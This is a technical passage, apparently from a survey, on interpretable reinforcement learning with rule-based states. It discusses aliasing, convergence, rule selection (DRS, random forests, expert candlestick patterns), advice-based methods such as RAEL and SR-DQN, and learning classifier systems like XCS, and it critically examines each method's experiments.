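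Gordon's agent keeps its policy fixed within an episode, takes some random actions and gradually shrinks its step size. During an episode, its corrections move the weights towards the values for the current policy. The next episode may have a different policy and therefore a different target. But only finitely many policies choose the highest-valued action except when acting at random, so all the targets lie within a bounded region. The weights must therefore also end up in a bounded region, though they may keep moving around inside it forever.

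Q-learning offers no such guarantee. With weighted sums, its values can grow without limit even when the agent updates its states according to a fixed policy. Designers who add up rule weights therefore have a reason to prefer Sarsa. Still, Gordon concedes that the region is too large for the proof to be of much practical use, and the proof gives little reason to believe that the learned values are good approximations. He expects that in practice only a few policies compete after the early exploration, which would allow much tighter bounds. He also assumes that no feature is redundant, and two rules that are always true together would violate this assumption.

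For someone reading the values, oscillation is worse than ordinary error. In the two-place example, a table printed on Monday might show a higher value for left, and one printed on Tuesday a higher value for right. Neither table is out of date, and further training won't settle which action is better.

The coin toss is the best that an agent can do there if it sees only the merged state. If it goes left with probability p, its average reward is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5. Always going left, or always going right, earns nothing after the first step. So the best memoryless policy (one that uses only the current state) may be random, whereas an agent with the full state never needs to randomise. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) therefore included random policies in the search, and *Reinforcement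 Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) offered an algorithm that can search them with a manageable amount of computation. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can't find a random policy. A random policy is also awkward to explain to the people who use it, such as air traffic controllers.

A rule about the past would be a simpler fix. "The agent went left last time" is true exactly when the agent is in the second place, so adding it brings the reward back to 1. The rule about three rising days has the same advantage over one about today's price alone, because it adds a little memory to the state.

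The learning method also matters. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best fixed memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But it also cites experiments by Loch and Singh in which Sarsa(λ) often did very well on such problems, where Q-learning often does poorly. It attributes the difference to Sarsa(λ) being geared more towards total reward than towards making successive estimates agree.

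Jong and Stone's example shows why eligibility traces help. With λ = 0, the agent judges its first move by the value of the merged state, which is the same after either move. With λ = 1, the errors of both steps add up to the difference between the old estimate and the reward the agent collected. That reward is 3 after A and at most 2 after B, so the agent learns to start with A even though the two situations are still merged. Traces can't help in the two-place example, because no single action is right in both places.

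### Why coarse rules can win early and lose late

Merging also greatly reduces how much an agent has to learn. A problem with 10,000 states and 4 actions has 40,000 action values. Five rules make at most 32 patterns, so there are at most 128 action values to learn. Trying every action 100 times in every state takes at least 4 million steps without merging, and at least 12,800 with 32 patterns.

Kearns and Singh, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, prove that Q-learning approaches the optimal policy fairly quickly as the number of observed transitions grows. But Abel and colleagues note that the number of samples many algorithms need grows as a power of the number of states, so an agent with few states can learn from far fewer samples.

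It also stops improving sooner. Suppose that rewards have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, that the agent tries all its actions equally often, and that merging puts a permanent error of 0.2 into every value. The average of n noisy rewards is typically off by about 1/√n. Ignoring everything else that happens in TD learning, the typical errors are then:

| Steps of experience | 40,000 values, no merging | 128 values, merged |
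|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 890,000 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The merged agent is well ahead at 100,000 steps, when the other agent has tried each action only two or three times per state. The other agent catches up at about 890,000 steps. After that the merged agent hardly improves, because nearly all its remaining error is the permanent error from the rules. If that permanent error were 0.5, the other agent would catch up at about 142,000 steps.

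Whether the late loss matters depends on how much experience the agent will ever get. A simulator can produce a million steps in an afternoon. The trading agent gets 250 evenings a year, so the finer table would need about 3,560 years to become as accurate as the coarse one, and the market would not stay the same for that long. For an agent like this, coarse rules could be more accurate as well as more readable.

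In practice, nobody knows the permanent error in advance. Abel and colleagues mention an algorithm by Jiang that uses statistical tests to choose between two candidate ways of merging, weighing the error from merging against the error from scarce data. Another approach is to start with a few rules and add more as experience accumulates, as Geramifard and colleagues do.

### Choosing rules by the values they separate

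A designer could avoid merging situations with different values by choosing rules that keep them apart. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents an algorithm for doing this. Its "concepts" are true-or-false statements about a situation, such as "the ball's speed exceeds a threshold", so each is a rule with a single test. A person or a language model supplies a large bank of concepts, and the algorithm picks a small number, k. Designers have usually chosen concepts by hand, training an agent on one selection after another to see which works.

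A toy example shows how the choice of rule affects reward. An agent on a loop of four positions, numbered 1 to 4, can move left, move right or stay. Positions 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, and the others give none. The agent can use only one rule to tell positions apart. With the rule "the number is even", it learns the optimal policy of staying on odd positions and leaving even ones, and it earns a return of 9.5. With the rule "the number is divisible by 3", it can't distinguish position 1 from positions 2 and 4, so it leaves position 1 when it should stay, and it earns 9.1. These figures are consistent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting position.

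The paper also proves that picking the best k rules is NP-hard, using a set of two-place problems much like the first one above. Each pair of places is worth w if some chosen rule separates them and w/2 if none does, so choosing the best rules means covering as many valuable pairs as possible, which is known to be hard.

The algorithm, called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from an agent that engineers have already trained without rules. It estimates that agent's action values and measures the distance between every two situations as the largest difference in value for any action:

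D(s,s′) = max |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)|, with the maximum over all actions a

An optimisation program then chooses at most k rules to minimise the total distance between situations that remain merged. The rules must also separate a given share of the pairs of situations in which the trained agent acts differently.

One version of the program has an added constraint that makes it handle pairs in order of distance, largest first. Raman and colleagues prove that, with this constraint and without the one on differing actions, the program chooses k rules that minimize the worst-case distance between merged situations. That distance is the ε in the bound of Abel and colleagues, so the guarantee carries over to the agent's loss. If the estimated action values are wrong by up to δ, the worst-case distance rises by at most 4δ.

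The experiments use a version that drops the ordering constraint, which the paper calls overly pessimistic, and requires the rules to separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs with different actions. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, which could leave one very damaging pair merged if that reduced the total. Restoring the ordering constraint made the results worse in a test with CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Guarding against the single worst pair apparently works poorly when there are few rules and the goal is average reward.

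Raman and colleagues tested DRS on CartPole, on MiniGrid (a grid in which the agent fetches a key to open a door), on the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and on a simulator of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The rule banks ranged from 12 rules for CartPole to 228 for Pong, with 44 for MiniGrid, and DRS could keep a quarter of the rules in each. The researchers compared DRS with three simpler methods: picking rules at random, picking those whose truth value varied most, and a "greedy" method that picked those that best accounted for differences in action values. They ran every experiment six times. The table shows how much more reward DRS earned than the best of the other methods.

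| Task | Exact rules | Error-prone rules, half of them corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +159% | +40% |
| MiniGrid | +28% | +87% |
| Pong | behind | +4% |
| Boxing | +5% | +0.5% |
| Insulin dosing | +44% | not tested |

The right-hand column involves neural networks, which in four of the tasks can also estimate from images whether each rule is true. At least 95 per cent of their estimates were right for most rules, and at least 85 per cent for rules about speed in CartPole. With these networks, DRS or a variant that allows for their errors performed best or close to best on all four tasks. The correction test simulated a user who sets a random half of the rules to their true values. For most tasks, the researchers first cut the networks' training short so that there would be more errors to correct. No people took part, so the test measures how sensitive the agent is to a correct input,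 not whether a person would notice the wrong one.

The large percentages are partly due to weak competitors. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 in CartPole means the full 500 points. CartPole agents with only two rules scored at most 38, and those with three rules and 95 per cent accuracy scored 77. In MiniGrid, 95 per cent accuracy was enough to score 93, but in Pong and insulin dosing it was not enough to score near the optimum. Choosing rules well reduces the loss from merging, but in CartPole the remaining loss was still about a quarter of the possible reward.

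Training curves for MiniGrid are consistent with half of the argument about early and late performance. Agents with more rules reached a higher final reward, as expected if merging causes a permanent error. The CartPole curves pointed the same way but were noisy. More accurate rules, by contrast, mainly made training faster. Raman and colleagues do not report that agents with fewer rules did better early on, so evidence for that half has to come from other experiments.

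In MiniGrid, DRS kept on average three of the four rules about which way the agent was facing and none of those about the horizontal position of the key or the door. The variance and greedy methods left out direction altogether. An agent that does not know which way it is facing can't tell whether to turn or walk on, so these two reasonable-sounding methods produced a clear case of aliasing.

A test on bird photographs gives DRS limited support. Most earlier studies of the dataset used 112 hand-picked features from its 312 descriptive features. DRS picked the same 112, and with only 80 it came within 0.6 per cent of the manual selection's accuracy. But taking the features that varied most gave the same 112, and labelling a photograph involves no sequence of decisions.

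The pattern tables in the experiments also stayed far smaller than their theoretical maximum. The 228 rules for Pong could in principle form 2²²⁸ patterns, a 69-digit number, but only 1,951 occurred in 200,000 steps of play. Most combinations are physically impossible or never come up when the agent plays well. The small tables kept the selection under ten minutes for every task.

Only the inputs of the finished agents are readable, because the chosen rules feed into neural networks with two hidden layers, of 64 units each for CartPole and up to 512 for Boxing. When the rules come from images, the network receives the raw score behind each true-or-false answer, not the answer itself. These scores may contain information that the rule's wording leaves out.

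DRS needs a trained agent to begin with, so it also can't save the effort of learning the task. The agent doesn't have to be very good. In MiniGrid, Raman and colleagues got equally useful rules from one trained for only 100,000 steps.

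## Experiments with rules fixed before learning: expert knowledge and random forests

Raman and colleagues' method requires a trained agent before it can select rules. Nicolas Bougie and Ryutaro Ichise instead fixed their rules first, drawing them from traders' lore and records of other markets, and then had an agent learn values for them. They introduced their algorithm, Sarsa-rb(λ), in 2018 with a trading task, and added visual navigation in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction Driven by External Knowledge* (2020). They claimed faster training and more reward than two neural methods, the deep Q-network (DQN) and deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), and more stable results than a third, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). All three date from 2017 or earlier, so the comparisons show only how rules fared against neural methods of that time.

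Bougie's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Improved Cognitive Capabilities* (2021), describes the method and experiments in detail in a chapter with the same title as the 2020 paper.

### From a tree to a rule

Bougie gets rules from people, from random forests and, for images, from a neural network.

The hand-made trading rules are 40 candlestick patterns. A candlestick shows the opening, highest, lowest and closing price of one period, and traders take certain sequences as signs that the price will rise or fall. Bougie measured how much the price had changed 14 days after each pattern and chose a recommended action based on that change.

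A random forest is a collection of decision trees that predicts by vote or by average. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a leaf, where the prediction is. Here is a small tree for predicting where a share price will be in two weeks:

1. Is the price below its monthly average? If not, predict no change.
2. If so, is volume more than 1.2 times its monthly average? If not, predict a fall.
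3. If so, did the price rise today? If it did, predict no change. If it did not, predict a rise.

Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a set of tests joined by "and", with "not" in front of each test that failed. The path to the last leaf gives this rule:

price below monthly average ∧ volume above 1.2 × monthly average ∧ price did not rise today

The leaf predicts a rise, so an engineer could attach the recommendation "buy" to it. The tree has four leaves, so it yields four rules. If a longer path tested volume again, at 1.5 times the average, the first test would become redundant and the engineer could drop it.

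Exactly one rule from each tree is true at any moment, so a single tree divides up the situations without gaps or overlaps. With 20 trees, 20 rules are true at once, much as one tile is active in each of Sutton's grids. A forest of 500 trees with 16 leaves each contains 8,000 rules, many of them near-duplicates, and has to be pruned before people can read it. A tree that loses rules this way no longer covers every situation.

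Several methods shrink such a collection. RF+HC (Mashayekhi and Gras, 2015) uses hill climbing, making small changes to a set of rules and keeping the changes that improve a score. RuleFit fits a weighted sum over all the rules, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the rules with nonzero weights. inTrees removes tests that contribute little and then selects a short list from the remaining rules. All three select rules by how well they help to predict the forest's label.

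Bougie uses a simplified version of the Mashayekhi and Gras method, which filters out redundant rules. The forest learned from 6,000 samples, each combining the last five prices and labelled by whether the price 14 days later was at least 0.5 per cent higher, at least 0.5 per cent lower, or in between. Bougie built 20 trees with a maximum height of 4 and reports 855 rules. That number is puzzling, because a tree with at most four tests on a path has at most 16 leaves, so 20 trees have at most 320. One forest for each of the three outside price records would allow up to 960, but the dissertation does not explain the count.

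### Sharing experience between similar rules

In Sarsa-rb(λ), the condition of each rule is a state with its own action values, and a default state covers observations that match no rule. Each rule also recommends an action, which affects only the starting values. Bougie draws the recommended action's starting value from a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.2, and sets the other actions to zero. About one draw in ten is negative, which places the recommended action below the others at the start. This matters little in the long run, since according to Bougie a designer can leave the recommendations out without much effect on performance once training has converged.

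The largest set of rules in the trading experiments had 3,240 states and so 9,720 action values, and the agent visits many of those states only rarely. To speed up learning, Bougie gives each rule "sub-states", which are shorter rules made from some of its tests. If one rule is A ∧ B ∧ C and another is B ∧ C ∧ D, they share the sub-state B ∧ C, and experience with the first rule also improves the estimate for the second. The agent adds the values of the sub-states to the rule's own value:

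Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Σ Q(u,a), summed over all sub-states u of s

In the experiments, Bougie kept only sub-states with at least three tests, to limit their number. A rule with four tests therefore has four sub-states, and a rule with three tests has none.

Sarsa-rb(λ) also adds values together, but it corrects them differently from the weighted sum described earlier. The weighted sum uses the error of the total to correct every true rule. Sarsa-rb(λ) uses that error only for the rule's own value, and corrects each sub-state's value by the error of its own estimate. Suppose that buying always earns 1 under a rule with four tests, and that γ is 0. Each of the four sub-state values goes to 1, so together they contribute 4. The total has to be 1, so the rule's own value goes to −3. Someone who read only that value would conclude that buying loses money. Bougie suggests inspecting the values to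 see how much each feature matters to a choice, but reports no learned values, so the reader can't tell how often this happens in practice.

Eligibility traces also spread to sub-states. When the agent visits a state, that state's trace rises by 1. The traces of its sub-states rise by e⁻ᵈ, which is between 0.37 and 1. Here d is a distance between 0 and 1 that grows with the number of tests in which the state and sub-state differ. Other sub-states that share at least two tests with the current rule rise by (e⁻ᵈ)²/P, where P is a constant. Bougie set P to 100, which limits this increase to 0.01. Almost all of the shared increase therefore goes to sub-states of the current rule, and very little goes to those of similar rules.

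The step size also depends on experience. If the agent has visited a state n times and its sub-states m times in total, the step size for that state is 1/(1 + n + √m). With 9 visits to the state and none to its sub-states, the step size is 0.1. After another 100 visits to the sub-states, it falls to 0.05 because the estimate is then based on more evidence.

Bougie describes a single active state at each moment but does not explain how the agent picks it when several rules are true. This is usually the case, because an observation matches one leaf in each tree of a forest. The agent could take the first rule in a list, the longest rule or the most frequent one. Each choice would group situations differently and produce different values, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which one Bougie used.

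### The trading experiments

The agent traded a stock index minute by minute. At each step it observed the opening, closing, highest and lowest price of the last minute, and could buy, hold or sell. Its reward was the gain or loss from its trades. Bougie used four price records, each covering two to five years. The agent trained on 80 per cent of one record and was tested on the remaining 20 per cent. The rules came from the other three records.

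The first experiment compared the two sources of rules, with sub-states and eligibility traces switched off. Agents with expert rules earned more on average than agents with random forest rules. Bougie found no link between the number of rules, which ranged from 855 to 3,240, and the quality of the agent.

In trading, the rules that took traders effort to produce worked better than the rules from existing data, which weakens one of the arguments for the method. *Introducing Human Guidance into Reinforcement Learning via Rule-based Representation* (Bougie, 2021), a summary for the university, presents rules from existing data as guidance that adds no human effort.

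The second experiment gave Sarsa-rb(λ) the expert rules, along with sub-states and traces, and compared it with DDPG and a recurrent DQN, which has some memory of past observations. Bougie tuned each method's settings separately and averaged the results over five runs. After training, Sarsa-rb(λ) earned about 3.3 times as much as DQN on the test data. DDPG earned less than Sarsa-rb(λ), but its results fluctuated less.

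Because all five runs used the same index, they give some evidence about luck in training but little about luck in the market. If the index rose throughout the test period, any agent that tended to buy would have done well, and Bougie does not compare the agents with a buy-and-hold strategy. Bougie also does not compare them with a trader who follows the recommended actions without learning, so it is unclear how much the learning added to the candlestick patterns.

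DDPG was also an odd baseline, because its designers built it for continuous actions, such as the force of a motor. Bougie had it output one number for each of the three actions and chose the action with the largest number.

The neural agents had only part of the same knowledge. Bougie pretrained them on the price records that supplied the rules, which is more than many such comparisons do, but doesn't describe how. They still lacked the 40 patterns that traders had already picked out of such records. A fairer test would feed the true-or-false answers of the 40 patterns into a DQN. If that agent did as well as Sarsa-rb(λ), the advantage would come from the traders' knowledge. If it did worse, that would suggest that the table of values over rules itself helps. The experiment as run cannot separate these two explanations. Bougie similarly notes in the dissertation's conclusion that an agent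 may do better than its rivals purely because it received much more knowledge.

*Combining Technical Trading Rules*, an undated poster by Tao from the University of Hong Kong, compares a conventional recurrent learner with one that combines standard trading rules by weight. The conventional learner made more money, the opposite of the result in the earlier trading experiment. The rule-based learner had less volatile results, and Tao considers it more interpretable. The two experiments used different learners, rules and markets, so they don't contradict each other, but Tao's result is a reason not to take the factor of 3.3 as typical.

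### The navigation experiment

The second task is a simple board game on a screen. The agent, a grey square, collects five blue circles of food and avoids green walls. Food earns 5 points, and the last piece earns 20. The agent loses 5 points for hitting a wall or leaving the board, and 0.2 for moving to an empty cell. It receives an 84-by-84-pixel image of its surroundings, so someone first has to turn the pixels into conditions for the rules.

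Bougie extracted rules from 100,000 images of random boards. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them, compressed each image. Objects appear in the compressed images as areas of strong activity, and a clustering algorithm sorted these objects into eight groups. Each object was also labelled with a colour name and its nearest neighbours in eight directions. A rule joins such facts with "and", and Bougie kept the 6,000 most frequent combinations.

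The filter was meant to keep only images followed by a positive or negative reward, because other objects have no immediate effect on the agent. But in this game even a move to an empty cell has a negative reward, so the filter as described would not exclude anything.

The comparison included PPO, which adjusts a policy network directly in small steps, and DQfD, a DQN that first learns from a person's play. A human player recorded 6,237 moves for DQfD. Bougie trained five agents with each method, and the table gives their average rewards.

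| Episodes of training | Sarsa-rb(λ) | PPO | DQfD | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 1.8 ± 1.0 | 5.2 ± 0.3 | −3.2 ± 0.9 |
| 80,000 | 9.4 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 3.0 | 9.2 ± 1.1 | −3.3 ± 0.8 |
| 160,000 | 16.6 ± 1.4 | 13.2 ± 3.4 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | −3.2 ± 0.8 |

DQN learned nothing in 160,000 episodes on a very easy game. DQfD, a DQN pretrained on demonstrations, reached 12.1, so such a network can evidently play the game reasonably well. The plain DQN probably got stuck or had poor settings, and beating it is not much of an achievement.

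PPO is the more informative comparison. It is level with Sarsa-rb(λ) at 80,000 episodes, but Sarsa-rb(λ) leads by 3.4 points at 160,000. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that lead is about twice its standard error, which is only suggestive with five agents per method. Scores vary clearly less between runs for Sarsa-rb(λ), which fits the 2020 paper's more modest claim that it is more stable than PPO. No method came close to mastering the game, since collecting all five pieces of food earns at least 40 points before penalties for moves.

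Sarsa-rb(λ) was behind DQfD at first and ahead of every other method at the end, which does not match the simple prediction that coarse states do better early and worse late. Perhaps 6,000 rules are fine enough for this board that merging states does little harm, and the human demonstrations gave DQfD a head start. The experiment may also have ended before Sarsa-rb(λ) could fall behind, since both it and PPO were still improving.

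The navigation agent is only partly understandable, although Bougie calls it understandable because its states are rules. Nobody labels the objects, so a rule refers to "an object of group 2" and the reader has to find out that group 2 is food. The agent also has 6,000 rules, each with four action values. In Glanois and colleagues' terms, the agent is decomposable once someone has worked out what the groups mean, but a person could not work through all of it.

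### What the forest's label leaves out

The trading forest predicts the price 14 days ahead, whereas the agent has to choose a trading action every minute. Rules that are good for the forest's prediction can therefore be poor states for the agent.

A tree places its tests where the label changes. Suppose every sample in one leaf has the label "rise", but some prices rose by 0.5 per cent and others by 10 per cent. Splitting that leaf would not improve the tree's predictions, which are already correct for every sample in it. For an agent, these situations have the same best action but very different values. Merging them can reduce the agent's reward, as in Jong and Stone's example.

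The forest is also trained only on prices, so its rules can't test whether the agent already owns the share. For the trading agent in the earlier examples, this would be serious aliasing, because the agent can sell only if it owns the share, yet the forest's rules are the same in both cases. A designer would have to add ownership to the state by hand.

The mismatch can also produce too many rules. If trading fees would exceed a gain of 0.5 per cent, the agent should hold whether the forest predicts "rise" or "no change". The tests that separate those two labels then divide the agent's experience among more states without helping it choose an action.

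An engineer can avoid the mismatch by training the forest on action values instead of price movements. *Learning a State Representation for a Game Agent's Reactive Behaviour* (Blank, 2015), a bachelor's thesis from Darmstadt, does this with fitted Q-iteration. The agent plays for a while and records each observation, action, reward and next observation. A forest then learns to predict the reward. In each later round, a new forest learns to predict the reward plus the discounted value that the previous forest gives to the best next action. Each round grows new trees, so only the form of their tests is fixed beforehand.

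Blank's game takes place on a plane with coins (100 points), walls (−50), enemies (−300) and grass, which has no effect. The agent sees everything within 10 units in each direction and can move up, down, left or right. The number of objects in view changes, so a fixed list of inputs would not suit the game. Blank's tests instead count objects inside a box, such as "there are fewer than five coins in this area". At each branching point, the program generates 500 random tests and keeps the one whose two branches have the least variation in action value. It rarely keeps tests about grass, so the forest largely ignores grass without anyone having to remove it.

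Blank compared four kinds of test and a simpler method, a linear model on a 10 × 10 grid of object counts. Every method started from a random policy, which loses about 100,000 points in 20,000 steps, and ran for 20 rounds. The figures are averages over five runs.

| State representation | Points in 20,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests (one coordinate against a threshold) | below 0 |
| Grid of counts with a linear model | about 20,000 |
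| Boxes of any size | about 70,000 |
| Boxes of a fixed size | about 100,000 |
| Boxes up to a maximum size | similar to fixed size |
| Human player | about 150,000 |

Changing the shape of the conditions took the same learner, with the same kind of forest, from failure to two thirds of a human's score. Completely random boxes did worse than limited ones because they were often too large or too narrow to separate useful situations. With large boxes, an agent might not distinguish an enemy one step away from one five steps away.

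The ranking changed when Blank added four sword actions to the game. Fixed boxes, which had looked like a good choice after the first experiment, became extremely unstable. Random boxes and boxes with a maximum size did best. The agent also learned steadily with ordinary tests, which had failed before, and ended with a positive score.

Adding information did not help either. Blank hid a pile of 20 coins near the edge of the world and gave one agent a small map, another an arrow pointing to the pile, and a third a view of the whole world. All three scored lower than an agent with only the local view, and the agent that saw the whole world scored barely higher than random play. Blank suggests that the agents found the pile too rarely to learn what the map and the arrow meant, while the extra objects made the state more complicated.

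Scores often collapsed after a good round. Blank attributes the collapses to discarding all earlier data each round. A good policy avoids enemies, so the next set of data contains few collisions, and the next forest no longer gives enemies a suitably low value. Updating the values five times before collecting new data made learning more stable and raised the score.

Blank aimed for a high score, and the finished forests would be hard to read. Branches normally keep splitting until fewer than 30 samples remain, so 20,000 samples and 30 trees produce roughly 20,000 leaves. Each test is easy to read, but the value of an action is an average over 30 leaves, one from each tree. Replacing price labels with action values solves one problem but doesn't make the forest smaller.

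### Rules as advice

In Sarsa-rb(λ), a rule's condition defines a state, and its recommended action adjusts the starting values. Bougie remarks that the recommendations hardly matter after training, which suggests that the condition is more valuable, but the dissertation gives no figures for agents without recommendations. Two newer studies emphasize advice more.

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) presents RAEL, a system that learns with help from an expert. RAEL describes situations by predicates, which are statements about objects and their relations, such as "the diver is visible" or "the player is left of the ladder". It learns action values with trees built from these predicates. After each round of training, it finds the situation in which its policy is most uncertain and presents it to the expert. The expert could answer three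 times in the Atari game Kangaroo and five times in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine.

The expert can give a preferred action alone or add which predicates were the reason for it. In one Seaquest situation, eight predicates were true: five about the positions of two divers relative to the submarine or the direction it faced, two about which divers were visible, and one that oxygen was low. The expert advised moving up. Without a reason, this advice applies only when all eight predicates are true. If the expert gives low oxygen as the reason, the advice applies whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are.

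The agent treats advice as a strong suggestion. It takes the advised action with a certain probability, then raises that action's value to slightly above that of every other action. Golivand and colleagues measured the average return after 300,000 steps and how many rules the finished agent followed from a recommended list written by GPT-5, a language model. They call the second measure policy fidelity, although it compares the agent with this list and not with another policy.

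| Help from the expert | Return, Kangaroo | Return, Seaquest | Rules followed, Kangaroo | Rules followed, Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | lower | lower | 25% | 21% |
| Preferred action | 51 | 40 | 75% | 44% |
| Preferred action and relevant predicates | 55 | 110 | 100% | 75% |

Naming the predicates nearly tripled the return in Seaquest and barely changed it in Kangaroo. The percentages for Kangaroo look more precise than they are, because the list had only four rules, of which the agent followed one, then three, then all four. Golivand and colleagues do not report the number of runs or the spread for RAEL, and they do not describe the expert. If the expert's advice resembled GPT-5's list, a higher score on that list would be expected.

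Golivand and colleagues also compared RAEL with PPO and with two methods that combine logic and neural networks, NUDGE and BlendRL. All three scored zero in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, NUDGE scored about 20 and the other two scored zero. None of the three received advice, and Golivand and colleagues note that neural methods typically need millions of steps. The games were also easier than the originals, with no thrown coconuts in Kangaroo and no missiles in Seaquest. The comparison therefore supports a claim about early learning in simplified games.

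Every version of RAEL already has "oxygen is low" in its description of the situation, so the expert's reason changes how widely the advice applies but adds no new distinction to the state. The table therefore doesn't compare advice on actions with knowledge about states. That comparison would require giving one agent the condition as part of its state and another agent the same knowledge only as advice, which neither this study nor Bougie's does.

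Broad advice can cause problems that narrow advice cannot. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, Golivand and colleagues gave the agent a rule before training that it should go up whenever it was on a ladder. The kangaroo has to climb ladders to reach its young, but the agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again. The rule had raised the value of going up, and the value of any move that leads to a ladder depends on the value of what the agent can do there. The agent therefore valued returning to the ladder, although the game gave no reward for it.

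The measured damage was smaller than this story suggests. With the ladder rule alone, the trained agent followed all three recommended rules for this version of the game, the same as with no advice. The agent dropped to two out of three only when the researchers combined the ladder rule with extra rewards for desirable behaviour. With an enemy monkey in the game, the agent followed one rule out of four both with and without advance advice.

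*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) presents SR-DQN, a system designed for rules that are incomplete or partly wrong. It trains a DQN on the ordinary observation and uses logical rules to suggest actions. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door of the same colour and walk to a goal. One rule amounts to "if there is a key and a door of the same colour, pick up the key". The rules can come from people or from an agent's behaviour in small, easy versions of the task, and the system then uses them in larger ones.

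When the agent explores, it picks the actions suggested by the rules more often than the others. When it follows its learned values, the system rescales those values in favour of the suggested actions. Both effects depend on ε, the probability of exploring, which starts high and falls during training, so the rules have the most influence early on, when the network has learned little. The designer uses a second setting, ρ, to specify how far to trust the rules.

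Veronese and colleagues tested SR-DQN in DoorKey and in OfficeWorld, a 9 × 12 grid where the agent delivers coffee and post or patrols three rooms. The agent receives no reward until it completes the task, and then receives between 0.1 and 1, depending on how many steps it took. They report that SR-DQN performs better and handles imperfect rules better than a method based on reward machines, which track progress through a task's sub-goals and reward the agent accordingly.

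The design makes that claim plausible, and it shows that errors in rules do less harm when the rules serve as advice than when they define the state. The DoorKey rule does not specify how to reach the door. When the rule is used as advice, this gap does little harm, because the network still receives its view of the surrounding 7 × 7 cells and can learn the way itself. The influence of misleading advice also fades as ε decreases. If the same rule were the agent's only state, it would merge every position on the grid, and the agent could not learn to tell them apart unless someone revised the rules.

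The ladder rule was also advice, and it still led the agent into a loop. Golivand and colleagues built the preference into the targets from which the agent learns its values, so it spread to the situations before the ladder. SR-DQN instead rescales values when the agent chooses an action and does not change the network's learning rule, so a bad suggestion wastes steps but does not add a false reward to the estimates.

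SR-DQN needs people to define the vocabulary of the rules, such as "same colour" or "locked", and to connect it to the observation, though the list need not be complete. A rule-based state requires some of the same work. The policy SR-DQN learns is still as hard to read as any other neural network's, and the rules don't show where the network has learned not to follow them.

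## Experiments with rules found during learning

The traders' patterns and Bougie's random forests supplied rules that stayed fixed while an agent learned values for them. An agent can also search for rules as it learns and keep those that help it predict its own action values, which requires no expert or outside data. But the agent then has to find the rules and the values at the same time, and each depends on the other.

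### Why moving targets make the search harder

In supervised learning, a rule that separates rising from falling prices in last year's records keeps doing so throughout training. TD targets change with the agent's own estimates, so a rule can fit them at one stage of training but not at another.

Suppose the trading agent buys one evening and sells the next. If volume was high when it bought, the price jumps and the sale earns €10. Otherwise the price stays the same and the sale earns nothing. All estimates start at zero and γ is 0.9, so the first target for buying is 0 whatever the volume, and a search for rules about buying finds no difference in targets to explain. Once the estimates for selling are accurate, the targets for buying are 9 when volume was high and 0 otherwise, and volume is the best test available. If the search has already discarded its volume rules, it has to find them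 again.

A rule can also fit the early targets well but be useless later. For example, an agent that still sells at bad moments learns low values for buying wherever the timing of the sale matters. A rule that picks out those situations may not help once the agent has learned when to sell.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Many Sensors and Actuators*, Josep Porta and Enric Celaya point out that a learner can't determine beforehand whether more training will correct a wrong prediction or a new rule is needed. Adding a rule after every large error produces many unnecessary rules, but if the learner waits, it may go on treating different situations alike.

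### Rules that compete to be accurate

Learning classifier systems have combined the two searches since John Holland introduced them in 1976. As *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) explains, one process estimates how useful each existing rule is, and an evolutionary algorithm uses these estimates to look for better rules. XCS, which Stewart Wilson published in 1995, has influenced modern versions the most.

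XCS keeps a population of rules, each with a condition, an action, a predicted payoff and a fitness. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) outlines the procedure. The agent finds the rules whose conditions are true and, for each action, adds up their predictions weighted by fitness. If two rules for buying predict 4 and 1 and have fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, the value of buying is 3.7. The agent takes the action with the highest value, then corrects the predictions of the matching rules for that action. Occasionally, a genetic algorithm selects fit rules that apply in the same situation, recombines and alters their conditions, and adds the offspring to the population. To make room, XCS deletes rules from anywhere in the population.

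XCS bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts payoff, whereas some related systems base it on the size of the predicted payoff. A rule that reliably predicts a €5 loss therefore survives, while a rule whose condition holds before both €10 gains and €10 losses tends to die out. This penalises aliasing without anyone specifying which situations a rule has merged. However, fitness is least reliable early in training, when the search has the most left to do, because the targets are still changing and nearly every prediction is inaccurate.

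Pier Luca Lanzi describes another weakness of XCS, which compares a rule's accuracy only with that of other rules that apply in the same situations. A rule that is the only one for some situation therefore has high fitness even when its predictions are poor, and it may produce offspring that make the agent perform worse.

*Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)* (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 publications on these systems. Lanzi and Loiacono, for example, have reduced XCS to a component that returns action values for a state and moves them towards a given payoff, so it can replace the table in Q-learning. The review also describes experiments with an XCS variant in which neural networks replaced the usual conditions, which could improve results on tasks with several steps. The usual conditions give a range for each variable, so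 they can only describe box-shaped regions. Readable rules may therefore lose some accuracy because of the shape of their conditions, however well the agent searches for them.

### Joining rules after large errors

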